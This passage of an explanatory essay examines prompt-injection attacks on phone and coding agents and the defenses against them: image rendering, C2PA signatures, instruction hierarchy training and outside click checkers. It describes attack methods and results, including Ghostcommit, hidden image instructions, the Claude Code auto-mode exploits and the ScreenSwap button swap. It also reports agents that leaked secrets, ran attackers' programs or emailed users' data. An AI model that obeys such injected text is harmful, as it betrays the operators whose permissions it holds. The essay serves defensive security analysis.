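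*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) marks untrusted text by converting all of it into pictures before the model reads it. The method relies on their finding that models given one instruction as text and a conflicting one as a picture were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text, depending on the model. On banking tasks, the strongest attacks they could find succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini 83.3% of the time with text and 31.0% with pictures. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 97.6% and 9.5%.

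A phone agent that works from screenshots already has this arrangement, with the request as text and the screen as a picture. That may be part of the reason such agents resist as often as they do. But it offers no further protection, and the method does not cover attacks designed as images. An agent that also fetches the screen's text as a list may lose some of the benefit, because strangers' words then arrive as text, which models obey more readily than words in a picture. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues also found that this difference shrinks when developers train a model on harmless instructions shown as pictures.

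Other proposals label parts of a picture. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends keeping overlays, and any text that software extracts from an image, as separate segments of the model's input. Extraction doesn't identify who wrote the text, so someone still has to supply the label. Two other designs take their labels from the interface's underlying structure rather than the pixels, then hide untrusted regions from the planning model. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses handwritten rules that refer to a web page's code, such as one that marks the body of every comment on a forum as untrusted. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* derives its rules from the accessibility tree, the structured list of interface elements that systems provide for screen readers, and by default treats any area with no entry there as untrusted.

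Sound is harder to divide than a screen because when two people speak at once, a microphone records the sum of their voices. The model in *EmbeddingGemma 2* converts audio in 40-millisecond pieces, each containing everything audible at that moment. The published defenses are mostly advice to the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) includes a prompt telling the model to ignore background noise and attend to meaningful speech. This doesn't help if the hostile instruction is meaningful speech. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the model examples of normal and hijacked replies. Processing the audio can also cause problems. A Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the work on image resizing to transformations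 of audio.

Camera input is the worst case because a camera pointed at a street has no equivalent of the list of windows a phone has before it merges them into one image. The machine may also need to obey some of what it sees, such as a stop sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls the resulting problem trust boundary confusion. The models it tested routinely ignored plain written instructions placed in the scene, so its attacks add attention-grabbing symbols and wording to make the models follow them.

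### When the agent gets only pixels

Some phone agents receive only images of the screen, with no structured data about what is on it. *AI Controls IPhone Via ESP32* (Skyforest, 2026) describes a project by Henry Yuan that lets an AI agent operate an ordinary iPhone. The phone mirrors its screen through AirPlay, Apple's wireless streaming system, and software converts the video into JPEG images for the agent. A microcontroller plugged into the phone acts as a USB mouse and keyboard. The project needs no Mac, no Apple developer account and no changes to the phone's software.

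*HIDAgent*, a toolkit by Bigham (2026), does something similar on both iPhones and Android phones, using a video cable and less than $30 of parts. It captures every frame at 1920 by 1080 pixels. The example's screen, held upright, would shrink to about 512 by 1080 pixels in that frame, so each captured pixel would replace about four and a half original ones. The notification would be 71 pixels high and still cover 6.6% of the screen.

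These agents avoid the attacks that depend on ADB. But neither system gives the agent app names, a window list or an accessibility tree, so rules like those in *Secure-CUA* would have nothing to refer to. Many developers prefer pixels to this structural data because models now read pixels well enough and the data is often wrong. Bigham cites studies that found at least one error in the structural data of more than 90% of iPhone screens, Android screens and web pages.

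### Why signed images do not solve the problem

Cryptographic signatures can establish where a file came from, so they may seem like a way to recover the missing sources. The leading standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is built around a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Some cameras and image generators attach a manifest automatically.

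Suppose the stranger's message contains a photo with a valid manifest. The chat app decodes the photo and draws a small copy in its window. SurfaceFlinger merges that window with the others, and the phone saves the result as a new file, without the manifest. Re-encoding a photo also strips its manifest, as do most uploads.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how a manifest can mark regions of interest in a picture, for example to show which part of a photo AI has changed. In principle, a phone could use the same feature to list the windows in a screenshot. The phone would first have to produce that list, because a signature cannot supply information that the phone has not recorded.

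If the phone signed each whole screenshot, the laptop could detect an app's changes to the saved file, which would defeat one of the July attacks. But the signature would not distinguish the packing list from the stranger's notification, since both were on the screen. The check may also miss some changes to the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the C2PA specifications guarantee detection of changes only outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions in the file that the check skips. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that valid provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the provenance depends on trust in the signer.

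### A true source is not permission

Even if the agent knew for certain that the message came from Alice, a friend of the operator, it would not have permission to send the operator's tax folder at her request, because the operator asked only for a packing list.

Ahn and Lee express this as two separate conditions on an action a:

Allow(a) = SourceEligible(a) ∧ TaskAuthorized(a)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first condition requires that the data in the action came from an acceptable source, and the second requires that the operator approved this action, with this object and this recipient. Alice's request fails the second condition even if it meets the first. An action can instead fail the first condition, for example if the operator approved a message to Alice but someone replaced the attachment with a file from a source the operator does not accept.

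An agent can't avoid the question of who wrote what by refusing to use anything that other people wrote. An operator who says "pay this bill" wants the agent to use the amount that the biller wrote. Ahn and Lee examined the correct solutions to the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. Of the 81 sensitive details they looked at, such as recipients, amounts and account numbers, 44 were not in the user's request and appeared only in the emails, files and other material that the agent had to read.

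## The view that this is an ordinary software flaw

An agent that has to use text written by strangers will sometimes use hostile text. On one view, this need not endanger the laptop whose permissions the agent uses, because the fault lies in the code that turned text from a phone into a command, and programmers know how to write that code safely.

The best evidence for this view comes from a July 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, although they call the weaknesses behind their seven attacks architectural. Their laptop takeover depended on an unsafe command string, a flaw they describe as "entirely preventable". If the commands had been built safely, the model could still have copied the malicious app's words, but Calculator would not have opened on the laptop.

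The mistake is also much older than language models. Web developers made it in database queries and learned to prevent it by sending the query and the user's text to the database separately.

### What the repairs do

Python, the language AppAgent uses, can start another program without using the laptop's shell. The programmer gives the operating system a list with the program's name and each argument as separate items. Because no shell on the laptop reads the list, a semicolon in the model's text is treated there as an ordinary character.

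The list protects only the laptop. ADB rejoins the arguments and passes them to the phone's shell, where the same punctuation could start an unwanted command. A framework therefore also has to quote the text for that shell or encode it. Open-AutoGLM, the one framework that resisted command injection, passes a list and converts the text to Base64 in the code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce. They also suggest rejecting text that matches known dangerous patterns, but only as a backup. People use semicolons and ampersands in ordinary messages, so a strict filter would reject some of those too.

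Streaming screenshots directly to the laptop, as MobA already did, prevents other apps from tampering with them. An agent that has to save a file can instead take several screenshots in quick succession and check that they match. iksnerd's *adb mcp* describes a phone-control tool that also streams screenshots, in its case to avoid corrupted images.

A framework can stop other apps from receiving typed text by addressing each broadcast to its own helper keyboard. It can also require a permission that Android grants only to apps signed with the same developer's key. AppAgent and AppAgentX never use the broadcast, so they needed neither measure.

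None of the five frameworks had more than one of these protections, and Mobile-Agent-v3 had none. But a developer could put all of them into one program without changing the model.

The remedies for the other four attacks are weaker. Raising the contrast of a screenshot may expose nearly transparent text or wash it out, but Zhang and colleagues expect it to miss some hostile images. They suggest guarding against fake login pages by checking which app is in front before and after each action, and by keeping a list of the apps a task should need. Their only remedy for the hidden corners is a workaround, blanking them out. They advise protecting shared memory and deleting temporary files to counter listening through accessibility, but this would not stop Android from reporting typed text to an accessibility service.

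These gaps matter less to the laptop than they seem to, because a repaired AppAgent can tap, swipe and type on the phone, but its software gives the model no action that touches the laptop's files. Hostile text could still mislead the agent into sending the wrong message from the operator's account, but it could not get the agent to delete a folder on the laptop. The ordinary-flaw view is therefore right about the laptop when the agent's actions are this limited.

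### Assistants that already have a shell

This view is hard to defend for coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and test software on their operators' computers. They can run shell commands because they could do little of that work otherwise. When an operator also connects a phone, the same model reads the phone's screen and decides what to run on the computer.

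Suppose text on the phone leads the model to issue a command. The assistant's software passes the command on exactly as written, and the operating system allows it. No program has mishandled a string, so developers have no such bug to fix.

This is closer to Hardy's story than the July attack was, because Tymshare's compiler had no bug of this kind either.

Google's ARTEMIS makes the combination easy to set up, because its installation script offers to connect ARTEMIS to any supported assistant it finds on the laptop. The assistant can then start tasks on the phone and collect screenshots and the phone's system log. Hostile text can also reach the assistant through the log, because any Android app can write to it without special permission.

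In an example request from Google, the user asks the assistant to build an app from the latest code, install it on the phone, open its login screen with a test account, check for unexpected pop-ups and return screenshots. To do this, the assistant has to run build commands on the laptop and examine whatever pops up on the phone.

ARTEMIS has two profiles. Flash, the faster one, uses a single model that looks at the screen and acts, and it has no ADB shell. Pro uses separate components to plan, act and check the result, and its tools include "ADB diagnostics", which suggests at least some shell access. An ADB shell runs commands on the phone, but the coding assistant also has a shell on the laptop, whichever profile the operator chooses.

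Pro also has what Google calls a "Safety Net", which checks the target of each action against the screen before ARTEMIS carries it out. This catches a tap on a button that has moved or disappeared, but it would not catch a tap on a real button that the model chose because of instructions in a stranger's text.

A similar connection for Claude, Android-MCP, joined Anthropic's directory of connectors in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Android-MCP* (2026), it works through ADB and Android's accessibility features and has nine tools, for actions such as clicking, typing and taking a snapshot of the screen, none of which is a shell. In a chat program with no command tool of its own, Claude could therefore use the phone without being able to run commands on the laptop, though Claude Code would still have its own shell.

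Anthropic warns users to install connectors only from developers they trust, because it cannot verify that the tools will work as intended. This is sensible advice for avoiding malicious or faulty connectors, but a trustworthy connector that works as intended will still deliver a stranger's message to the model.

Other developers have made different choices about the phone's shell. Replicant MCP includes an ADB shell tool, according to Anthropic's July directory entry, *Replicant MCP* (2026). FlashZ's *adb-mcp* offers 90 tools but leaves unrestricted shell access off unless the operator turns it on. That default limits the damage a misled assistant can do to the phone, but it doesn't restrict a shell the assistant already has on the laptop.

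Google's Android CLI, a set of typed commands for app developers, makes it hard to separate access to a phone's screen from access to a laptop's shell. Milanovic and Trengrove (2026), in *Android CLI Now Stable 1.0*, present it as a tool for any agent, including Claude Code and Codex. One command saves a picture of a connected phone's screen, and another returns an app's layout (Android Developers, *Android CLI Specialist*). An assistant that uses these commands needs the shell just to look at the phone. Its operator could permit only those commands, but an assistant that also builds software will need many more.

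### Image files that coding assistants obeyed

Two experiments published in July 2026 tested whether assistants act on instructions in pictures. Both used image files stored with a project's code.

The ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City called its attack Ghostcommit. The attacker proposes adding a picture and a file of coding conventions to a software project. Coding assistants read such files automatically and treat them as project policy. The file refers to the picture, which contains instructions to copy the project's passwords and keys into its source code in disguised form. Nothing happens until a developer later asks an assistant for a routine feature. The assistant includes the secrets in the feature's code, and the attacker can read them once the developer publishes it.

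The group tried eleven combinations of coding tool and model. *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026), an account of the work by the software company Hyrax, gives the outcomes for ten of them.

| Coding tool | Leaked the secrets with | Did not leak them with |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | None |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus, which wrote the secrets into the code and then deleted them |
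| Claude Code | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 |

These are outcomes for each combination, not success rates, but they give the ordinary-flaw view some support because Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in two tools and refused in another. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes this difference to the software around the model, which determines what files to load, which conventions to trust and what safeguards to apply. Developers can improve that software, but in Claude Code the attack failed because the model refused, describing the taking of the secrets as inappropriate. The model may not refuse next time, whereas a command built from a list is safe regardless of the model's output.

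*Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes the other experiment, by the AI security company DeepKeep. A user asks a model to set up a website from publicly available code. One of the pictures in that code contains a hidden instruction to create an extra administrator account with login details the attacker chose. DeepKeep wrote the instruction in white on a white background, or distorted the words so that text-recognition software could not read them.

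All four models DeepKeep tested, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, followed the instruction in both forms. DeepKeep says they would have refused the same words if given as ordinary text. This fits poorly with *Render Before Reading*, which found that models follow instructions in text more readily than in pictures, though the two studies used different models and tasks. DeepKeep gives no trial counts, so its result shows that the attack can work but not how often.

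### Claude Code in auto mode

Claude Code refused in the Ghostcommit tests, but at least one other attack on it has worked. In June, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN program had already gotten it to run malicious commands by hiding prompts in harmless-looking code projects, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). The commands gave the attacker remote access to a developer's machine.

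Two tests in August used a newer model, Opus 5, in Claude Code's auto mode, which runs routine actions without the operator's approval. A second model checks the actions and can block those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on 14 August.

veganmosfet (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, started with a project that contained a single image file and gave Claude Code a standard command to examine the project. The picture held the beginning of a trail of clues. Claude Code followed the trail to a website, downloaded a program and ran it on the laptop in 6 of 10 trials. In the other four, the second model blocked the program. Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty, and the true rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence. The tester also called this combination of model and safeguard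 the hardest target for prompt injection so far.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had a higher success rate with an attack from a web page. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported on 1 September that when Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarize the page, it ran his code in up to 80% of attempts. The site led the agent to download an archive of encoded records and a program to decode them. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder, as Rehberger had planned. When the new decoder tried to load a standard Python component, Python instead loaded a file of the same name from the archive, which contained Rehberger's code.

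*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) quotes Rehberger's account of a few runs in which Claude noticed the problem and tried to run a command that would have stopped the hostile program, but auto mode blocked it.

Willison later added the correction that this case is not prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the page. The attacker set up the agent's environment so that the agent's reasonable steps led to harm. It is still a confused deputy, since someone with no permission on the laptop used the agent's permission to run code there. But it is weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim that assistants obey what they read.

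Supporters of this view could point out that Python's default of loading a local file first is a familiar software problem. Python has a setting that prevents it, and Anthropic could turn that setting on for everything Claude Code runs. This would probably have stopped Rehberger's version. However, the vulnerable program did not exist until the model wrote it, and the next one may be vulnerable in some other way. Developers cannot inspect every program an assistant will write before it exists, whereas they can repair AppAgent's typing function once.

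According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that the behavior is working as designed. That reply fits the case against the ordinary-flaw view, since Claude Code is supposed to download files, write programs and run them, and it did. However, a company can have its own reasons for declining to call something a flaw, and Rehberger clearly thinks the risk is real. He advises running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, away from the operator's files and passwords. Willison endorses this advice, which also does not depend on finding a bug.

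### From image files to phone screens

None of these experiments involved a phone. The images came from code projects, and the laptop received the web page directly. The claim that a phone screen could lead a coding assistant to misuse its shell is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one because phone connectors already deliver screenshots to models that can run commands, and some of those models have acted on instructions in pictures.

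The success rates do not carry over. Ghostcommit's picture had the backing of a file that assistants treat as project policy, and a message on a phone would not. The August tests gave Claude Code puzzles, which kept it working toward the attacker's goal for many steps. A notification that appears while an assistant is checking a login screen gives an attacker less opportunity to do the same. But in July, AppAgent's model treated a false system notice on a phone screen as real, and a tester who asks an assistant to look for unexpected pop-ups is asking it to pay attention to this kind of text.

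## The view that better-trained models will resist the attack

Claude Code withstood the Ghostcommit attack because its model read the instructions in the picture and declined to follow them. If every model did this every time, a stranger's words on a phone screen would be harmless, even if the assistant had a shell on the laptop. Supporters of this view think training is bringing models close to that point. In several tests from 2026, fewer than 4% of attacks on the leading models succeeded.

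### Training a model to rank instructions

*GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), describes the main idea behind this training, the instruction hierarchy. Each input is labeled with its source, such as the system, the developer, the user or a tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

The instruction hierarchy suits a phone agent quite well. If the agent's software submits each screenshot as the output of a tool, everything on the screen gets the lowest rank, and the model doesn't need to know which app drew which part. The model can still read the amount on a bill, because the ranking applies only to instructions. But a framework that attaches the screenshot to the operator's message gives both the same rank. The model also enforces the hierarchy through a learned preference, which can fail.

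OpenAI strengthens that preference with a second model, GPT-Red, which it trained to attack. The training software pauses an ordinary task when the defending model is about to read outside material. GPT-Red may rewrite one part of that material, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. It tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version based on the responses. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task. Both models are trained on the result, so each faces a stronger opponent in the next round. In some exercises the defender works from computer screenshots, and GPT-Red has to deliver its attack as an image.

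OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, compares the attacker GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a large public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with AI companies and government institutes. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for a conclusion it has already reached. That attack could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not refuse more legitimate requests, which matters because a model can also score well by refusing to do much.

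### From the 2025 phone tests to current rates

Phone tests from 2025 show how much room there was for improvement. *Practical and Stealthy Touch-Guided Jailbreak Attacks on Deployed Mobile Vision-Language Agents* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) presents three Android apps, for messaging, notes and smart-home control, that behave normally for people. Each app has a hostile instruction built into its screens, so it needs no special permission. Taps sent through ADB register almost no contact area or pressure, which lets the app distinguish an agent's taps from a person's. When it detects an agent, it briefly shows the instruction, in time for the agent's next screenshot.

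The attacker could not revise the instruction once the app was on the phone. Even so, the agent running on GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in its plan 82.5% of the time and carried it out 75.0% of the time. In one example, it emailed the user's private information to the attacker. The other 2025 study, described earlier, is consistent with these results.

OpenAI did not start training its models against GPT-Red's predecessors until GPT-5.2, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to how a current model would behave on a phone.

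Companies now publish attack rates in system cards, the reports on a model's tests that accompany its release. VentureBeat and manveerc, in *The Prompt Injection Problem*, give the February figures in the table below. The June coding result comes from Digital Applied (2026), and the remaining Claude results come from The Decoder. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October result, and the GPT-5.6 figure comes from Wallace and colleagues.

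| Model, with 2026 date | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Screen-based system, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February | Computer use, one attempt, all safeguards on | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
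| GPT-5.6, July | Competition scenarios, with GPT-Red adapting its attacks | Under 4% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's measure of indirect injection | 2.87% |

Gray Swan is a security company whose tests several AI developers use. All the models in the table now have successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's card for its newest models, and that card includes a section on prompt injection. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 are also newer than the models in the table.

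Attack success rates depend heavily on what the model is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without added safeguards, but a single attempt against it on a screen-based system succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 0% in coding and 8% in computer use. A low rate in coding is therefore weak evidence that an agent that reads a phone's screen will resist the attack.

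A model's resistance also depends on the route of the attack. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the person chatting with the model, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, the kind that would reach an agent through a phone screen. Indirect attacks succeeded nearly 290 times as often.

Opus 5's browser result is the best evidence yet for this view, because a browser agent also acts on pages that strangers wrote. But if the 129 scenarios were independent, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's claim of near-immunity applies to the company's own software. An operator who connects the same model to an open-source phone framework may not get the safeguards that come with Anthropic's browser agent. Browser pages also lack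 the notifications and floating layers that strangers can use to reach a phone agent.

### Attackers who adapt

In August, a month after Anthropic published those results, the same model, Opus 5, ran a stranger's program in 6 of veganmosfet's 10 trials. The tasks differed, and a person had built the August attack specifically for Claude Code.

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks measures how well it resists those particular attacks. Developers can train the model on them, or on similar ones, until hardly any succeed, but an attacker can then study the finished model and write new ones.

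Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by testing twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defense and repeatedly revised them according to what worked, using several kinds of automated search as well as human testers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Some of these defenses relied on training the model, as the laboratories do, though with far less computing power.

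Wallace and colleagues cite this study as a reason for building GPT-Red, and Milad Nasr is an author of both papers. The objection to fixed tests applies less to GPT-5.6, which was tested against an attacker that could revise its attacks. That attacker also had advantages that the author of a phone message would lack. It had access to the user's latest message, could query the model repeatedly, and during training often had access to the probabilities the model assigned to each word. The test also left out the safeguards that a finished product would have around the model. A rate under 4% in those conditions is good evidence of resistance.

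The test is weaker evidence about other attackers, because OpenAI ran it with GPT-Red, the same model that had written GPT-5.6's training attacks. Wallace and colleagues checked how far the training carried over by withholding GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire kinds of task from it. GPT-5.6's success rate against this unseen material ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Scoring errors kept any model from reaching 100%, so they account for some of the failures, but the training clearly carried over only in part.

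GPT-Red's training also assumed that an attacker cannot change certain privileged files, including the one that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding assistant. Ghostcommit worked by adding a file of project conventions, which assistants trust in much the same way. The assumption is reasonable for an attack that arrives as a message on a phone, but a model can score well against GPT-Red without having been tested on every route to the laptop.

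An attacker can also test messages on a simulation of an agent before attacking the real one. OpenAI had GPT-Red do this with an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red tried many messages on the simulation and sent the best one to the real agent, with invented details suggesting that it came from an administrator. The real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. That made it a confused deputy, because customers have no right to set prices.

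An attacker could rehearse against a phone agent in the same way, by installing the same open-source framework and paying for the same model. Ding and colleagues' attacker had only one chance on each victim's phone, but could fail any number of times in rehearsal.

### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

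P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 1% and n = 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A published rate therefore depends heavily on how many attempts it covers. Opus 5's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is the rate after 15 attempts. If it were the rate for one attempt, the formula would give 26% after 15.

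The formula can be checked against two Claude models with published rates for both one attempt and many. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
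| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen-based, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

With safeguards on, the last figure fell to 57.1%. For Sonnet 4.6, manveerc reports 50% when attackers have unlimited attempts, whereas the formula would give nearly 100%.

The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose a model always obeys the hostile text in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 95. A single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average. A hundred attempts at each scenario still succeed in only those 5, although the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success. Real scenarios are less extreme, but whenever their difficulty varies, the average chance of at least one success rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

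An attacker can do better by learning from each failure than by making independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could revise each attempt based on the previous ones than when it started afresh every time. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

On a phone, a stranger can make a hundred attempts by sending the same message to a hundred operators, but these attempts are far from independent if all the agents use the same model. If the message works on one agent, it will probably work on many. Compared with independent attempts at the same average success rate, the sender is then less likely to succeed even once, but will reach more victims after finding a message that works. Repeated attempts within a single task are similarly related, since an agent that stays in one chat captures the same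 hostile message again and again.

The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on what a successful attack can do. One success in a hundred might be tolerable if the result is a wrong tap, but probably not if it is a stolen folder of tax records. This is the main reason *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives training only a supporting role. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Google, NVIDIA and Gray Swan, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the software around it. The laboratories don't claim that training is enough either. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and Anthropic used almost the same words about prompt injection in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which introduced the defenses of Opus 4.5.

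### Sharper perception and better judgment

People disagree about whether more capable models will make the problem better or worse. Capability can help an attacker, because a model can only obey text it can read, and current models read almost all of the nearly transparent text in the July trials. Ding and colleagues also found that once hostile text had changed an agent's plan, the more capable commercial models were more likely to carry out the new plan. The researchers attribute this to better instruction-following and closer agreement between what those models plan and what they do.

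However, attacks have succeeded less often as models have become more capable. When Wallace and colleagues replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on early GPT-5 models as on newer ones. The newer models had also received more training against attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that greater capability caused the decline.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet in Anthropic's July results Opus 5 did slightly better on the Gray Swan benchmark, with 2.0% against 2.8%. The gap is small, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, scored 2.6%. Still, the most capable model was not the most resistant, which is weak evidence that resistance depends on more than general ability.

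The worry that better perception will give attackers new openings also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Models already miss little faint text, so seeing better would add few openings. Better judgment could still help a good deal, for example by making a model suspicious of a system notice that asks for a pause before the next screenshot.

Good judgment, however, requires enough information. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable", and some deceptions would confuse anyone who saw only the screen. Suppose the operator asks the agent to pay Alice, and the latest message from Alice's account gives new bank details. If a thief has taken over the account, the screenshot looks exactly as it would if Alice had changed banks. A careful person would phone her to check. A well-trained agent could stop and ask the operator, but it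 would have to ask about genuine changes too.

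## The view that each action should be checked outside the agent

Supporters of outside checks argue that a separate component, with its own information about the screen and the action, should approve each action before it happens. An agent that stops to ask about Alice's new bank details has noticed a reason for doubt, but one that has misread the screen has no such reason. If it mistakes a "Delete" button for "Save", reviewing its decision won't reveal the error, because the review relies on the same misreading.

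That component can also use information the agent doesn't have. A payment checker with a list of past payees could detect that Alice's account number is new, even though the screenshot looks normal. It can also keep working after hostile text has manipulated the model, provided the same text doesn't manipulate the checker.

### Clicks that land on the wrong button

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Confused Deputy* that each action should be checked outside the agent when the agent works through screenshots and clicks. The agent's command may contain only a position, such as 450 pixels across and 320 down. Ordinary access control can't distinguish a click there that closes a window from one that deletes an account.

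The paper defines a visual confused deputy event as one in which the model chooses a click from the screenshot it received, and

e_actual ≠ e_perceived

Here e_perceived is the screen element the model meant to click, and e_actual is the element at the click position on the real display. The two can differ if the model makes an error in visual grounding, the step that turns a target such as "the Send button" into coordinates. Someone may also have altered the screenshot before the model received it, or the screen may have changed before the click.

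This definition is broader than Hardy's because it includes misclicks that no other party tried to cause. Liu and colleagues treat misclicks as a security problem partly because a deliberate attack can look exactly like one. How easily an attack can pass for a misclick depends on how often agents misclick, and the paper's figures come from older models.

The demonstration, called ScreenSwap, uses a security team's dashboard with two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and a restricted "Admin: Reset Credentials". An attacker who has compromised the agent's software swaps the pictures of the two buttons in the screenshot. A model selecting "Acknowledge Alert" would then give the position of the reset button. The researchers swapped the pictures and, instead of running a model, clicked where one would have clicked. The reset dialog opened.

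An attacker who controls the agent's software could usually send that click without deceiving the model. The swap mainly helps hide the attack, because the log shows that the model chose a harmless button. On a phone, however, an attacker may not need to control the agent, since the malicious app in the July study altered saved screenshots from outside the agent.

### Checking the target and the stated reason

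Liu and colleagues place their checker between the model and the display. For each click, it receives the screenshot, the click's position and the model's written reasoning. It compares the 100-by-100-pixel square around the click with sample pictures of permitted and restricted buttons, and the reasoning with sample descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. A small model turns every picture and sentence into a list of 384 numbers, and the checker gives each new item the label of the most similar sample. In the basic design, it blocks the click if either label is "restricted". The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-center processor.

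The larger of two main tests used 260 screenshots of professional software. The researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each, for 1,040 cases. They scored the checker by F1, which combines precision P, the share of its blocks that were justified, with recall R, the share of wrong clicks that it blocked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best version had a recall of 87.4% and a precision of about 96%, for an F1 score of 0.915. The smaller test used 20 clicks, half of them for dangerous purposes, on plain grey buttons with labels such as "Send" and "Run".

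| Test | Picture alone | Reasoning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 clicks in professional software | 0.889 | 0.857 (blocked every click) | 0.915 |
| 20 clicks on plain grey buttons | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The score of 0.915 is not far above the 0.857 that a checker would get by blocking every click, because three-quarters of the clicks in that test were wrong. The best version also blocked 11.2% of the correct clicks. If an agent misclicks once in 100 clicks, then over 10,000 clicks the checker would catch about 87 of the 100 errors and block about 1,109 correct clicks, so more than nine in ten of its blocks would be false alarms.

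The perfect score on the grey buttons should also be interpreted cautiously. Safe and dangerous buttons looked the same, so the pictures were no help. The reasoning was enough because it stated the dangerous purpose outright, for example that the agent was sending stolen keys to an outside server. A deceived model would not state such a purpose, and in ScreenSwap it would write that it was acknowledging an alert.

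Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a third test, which used 13 scenarios from an existing set of safety tests for computer-use agents. The checker blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven harmful actions involved a mismatch between the model's intention and the button. The checker blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous, regardless of what the model intended.

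### Why this check does not protect the laptop's shell

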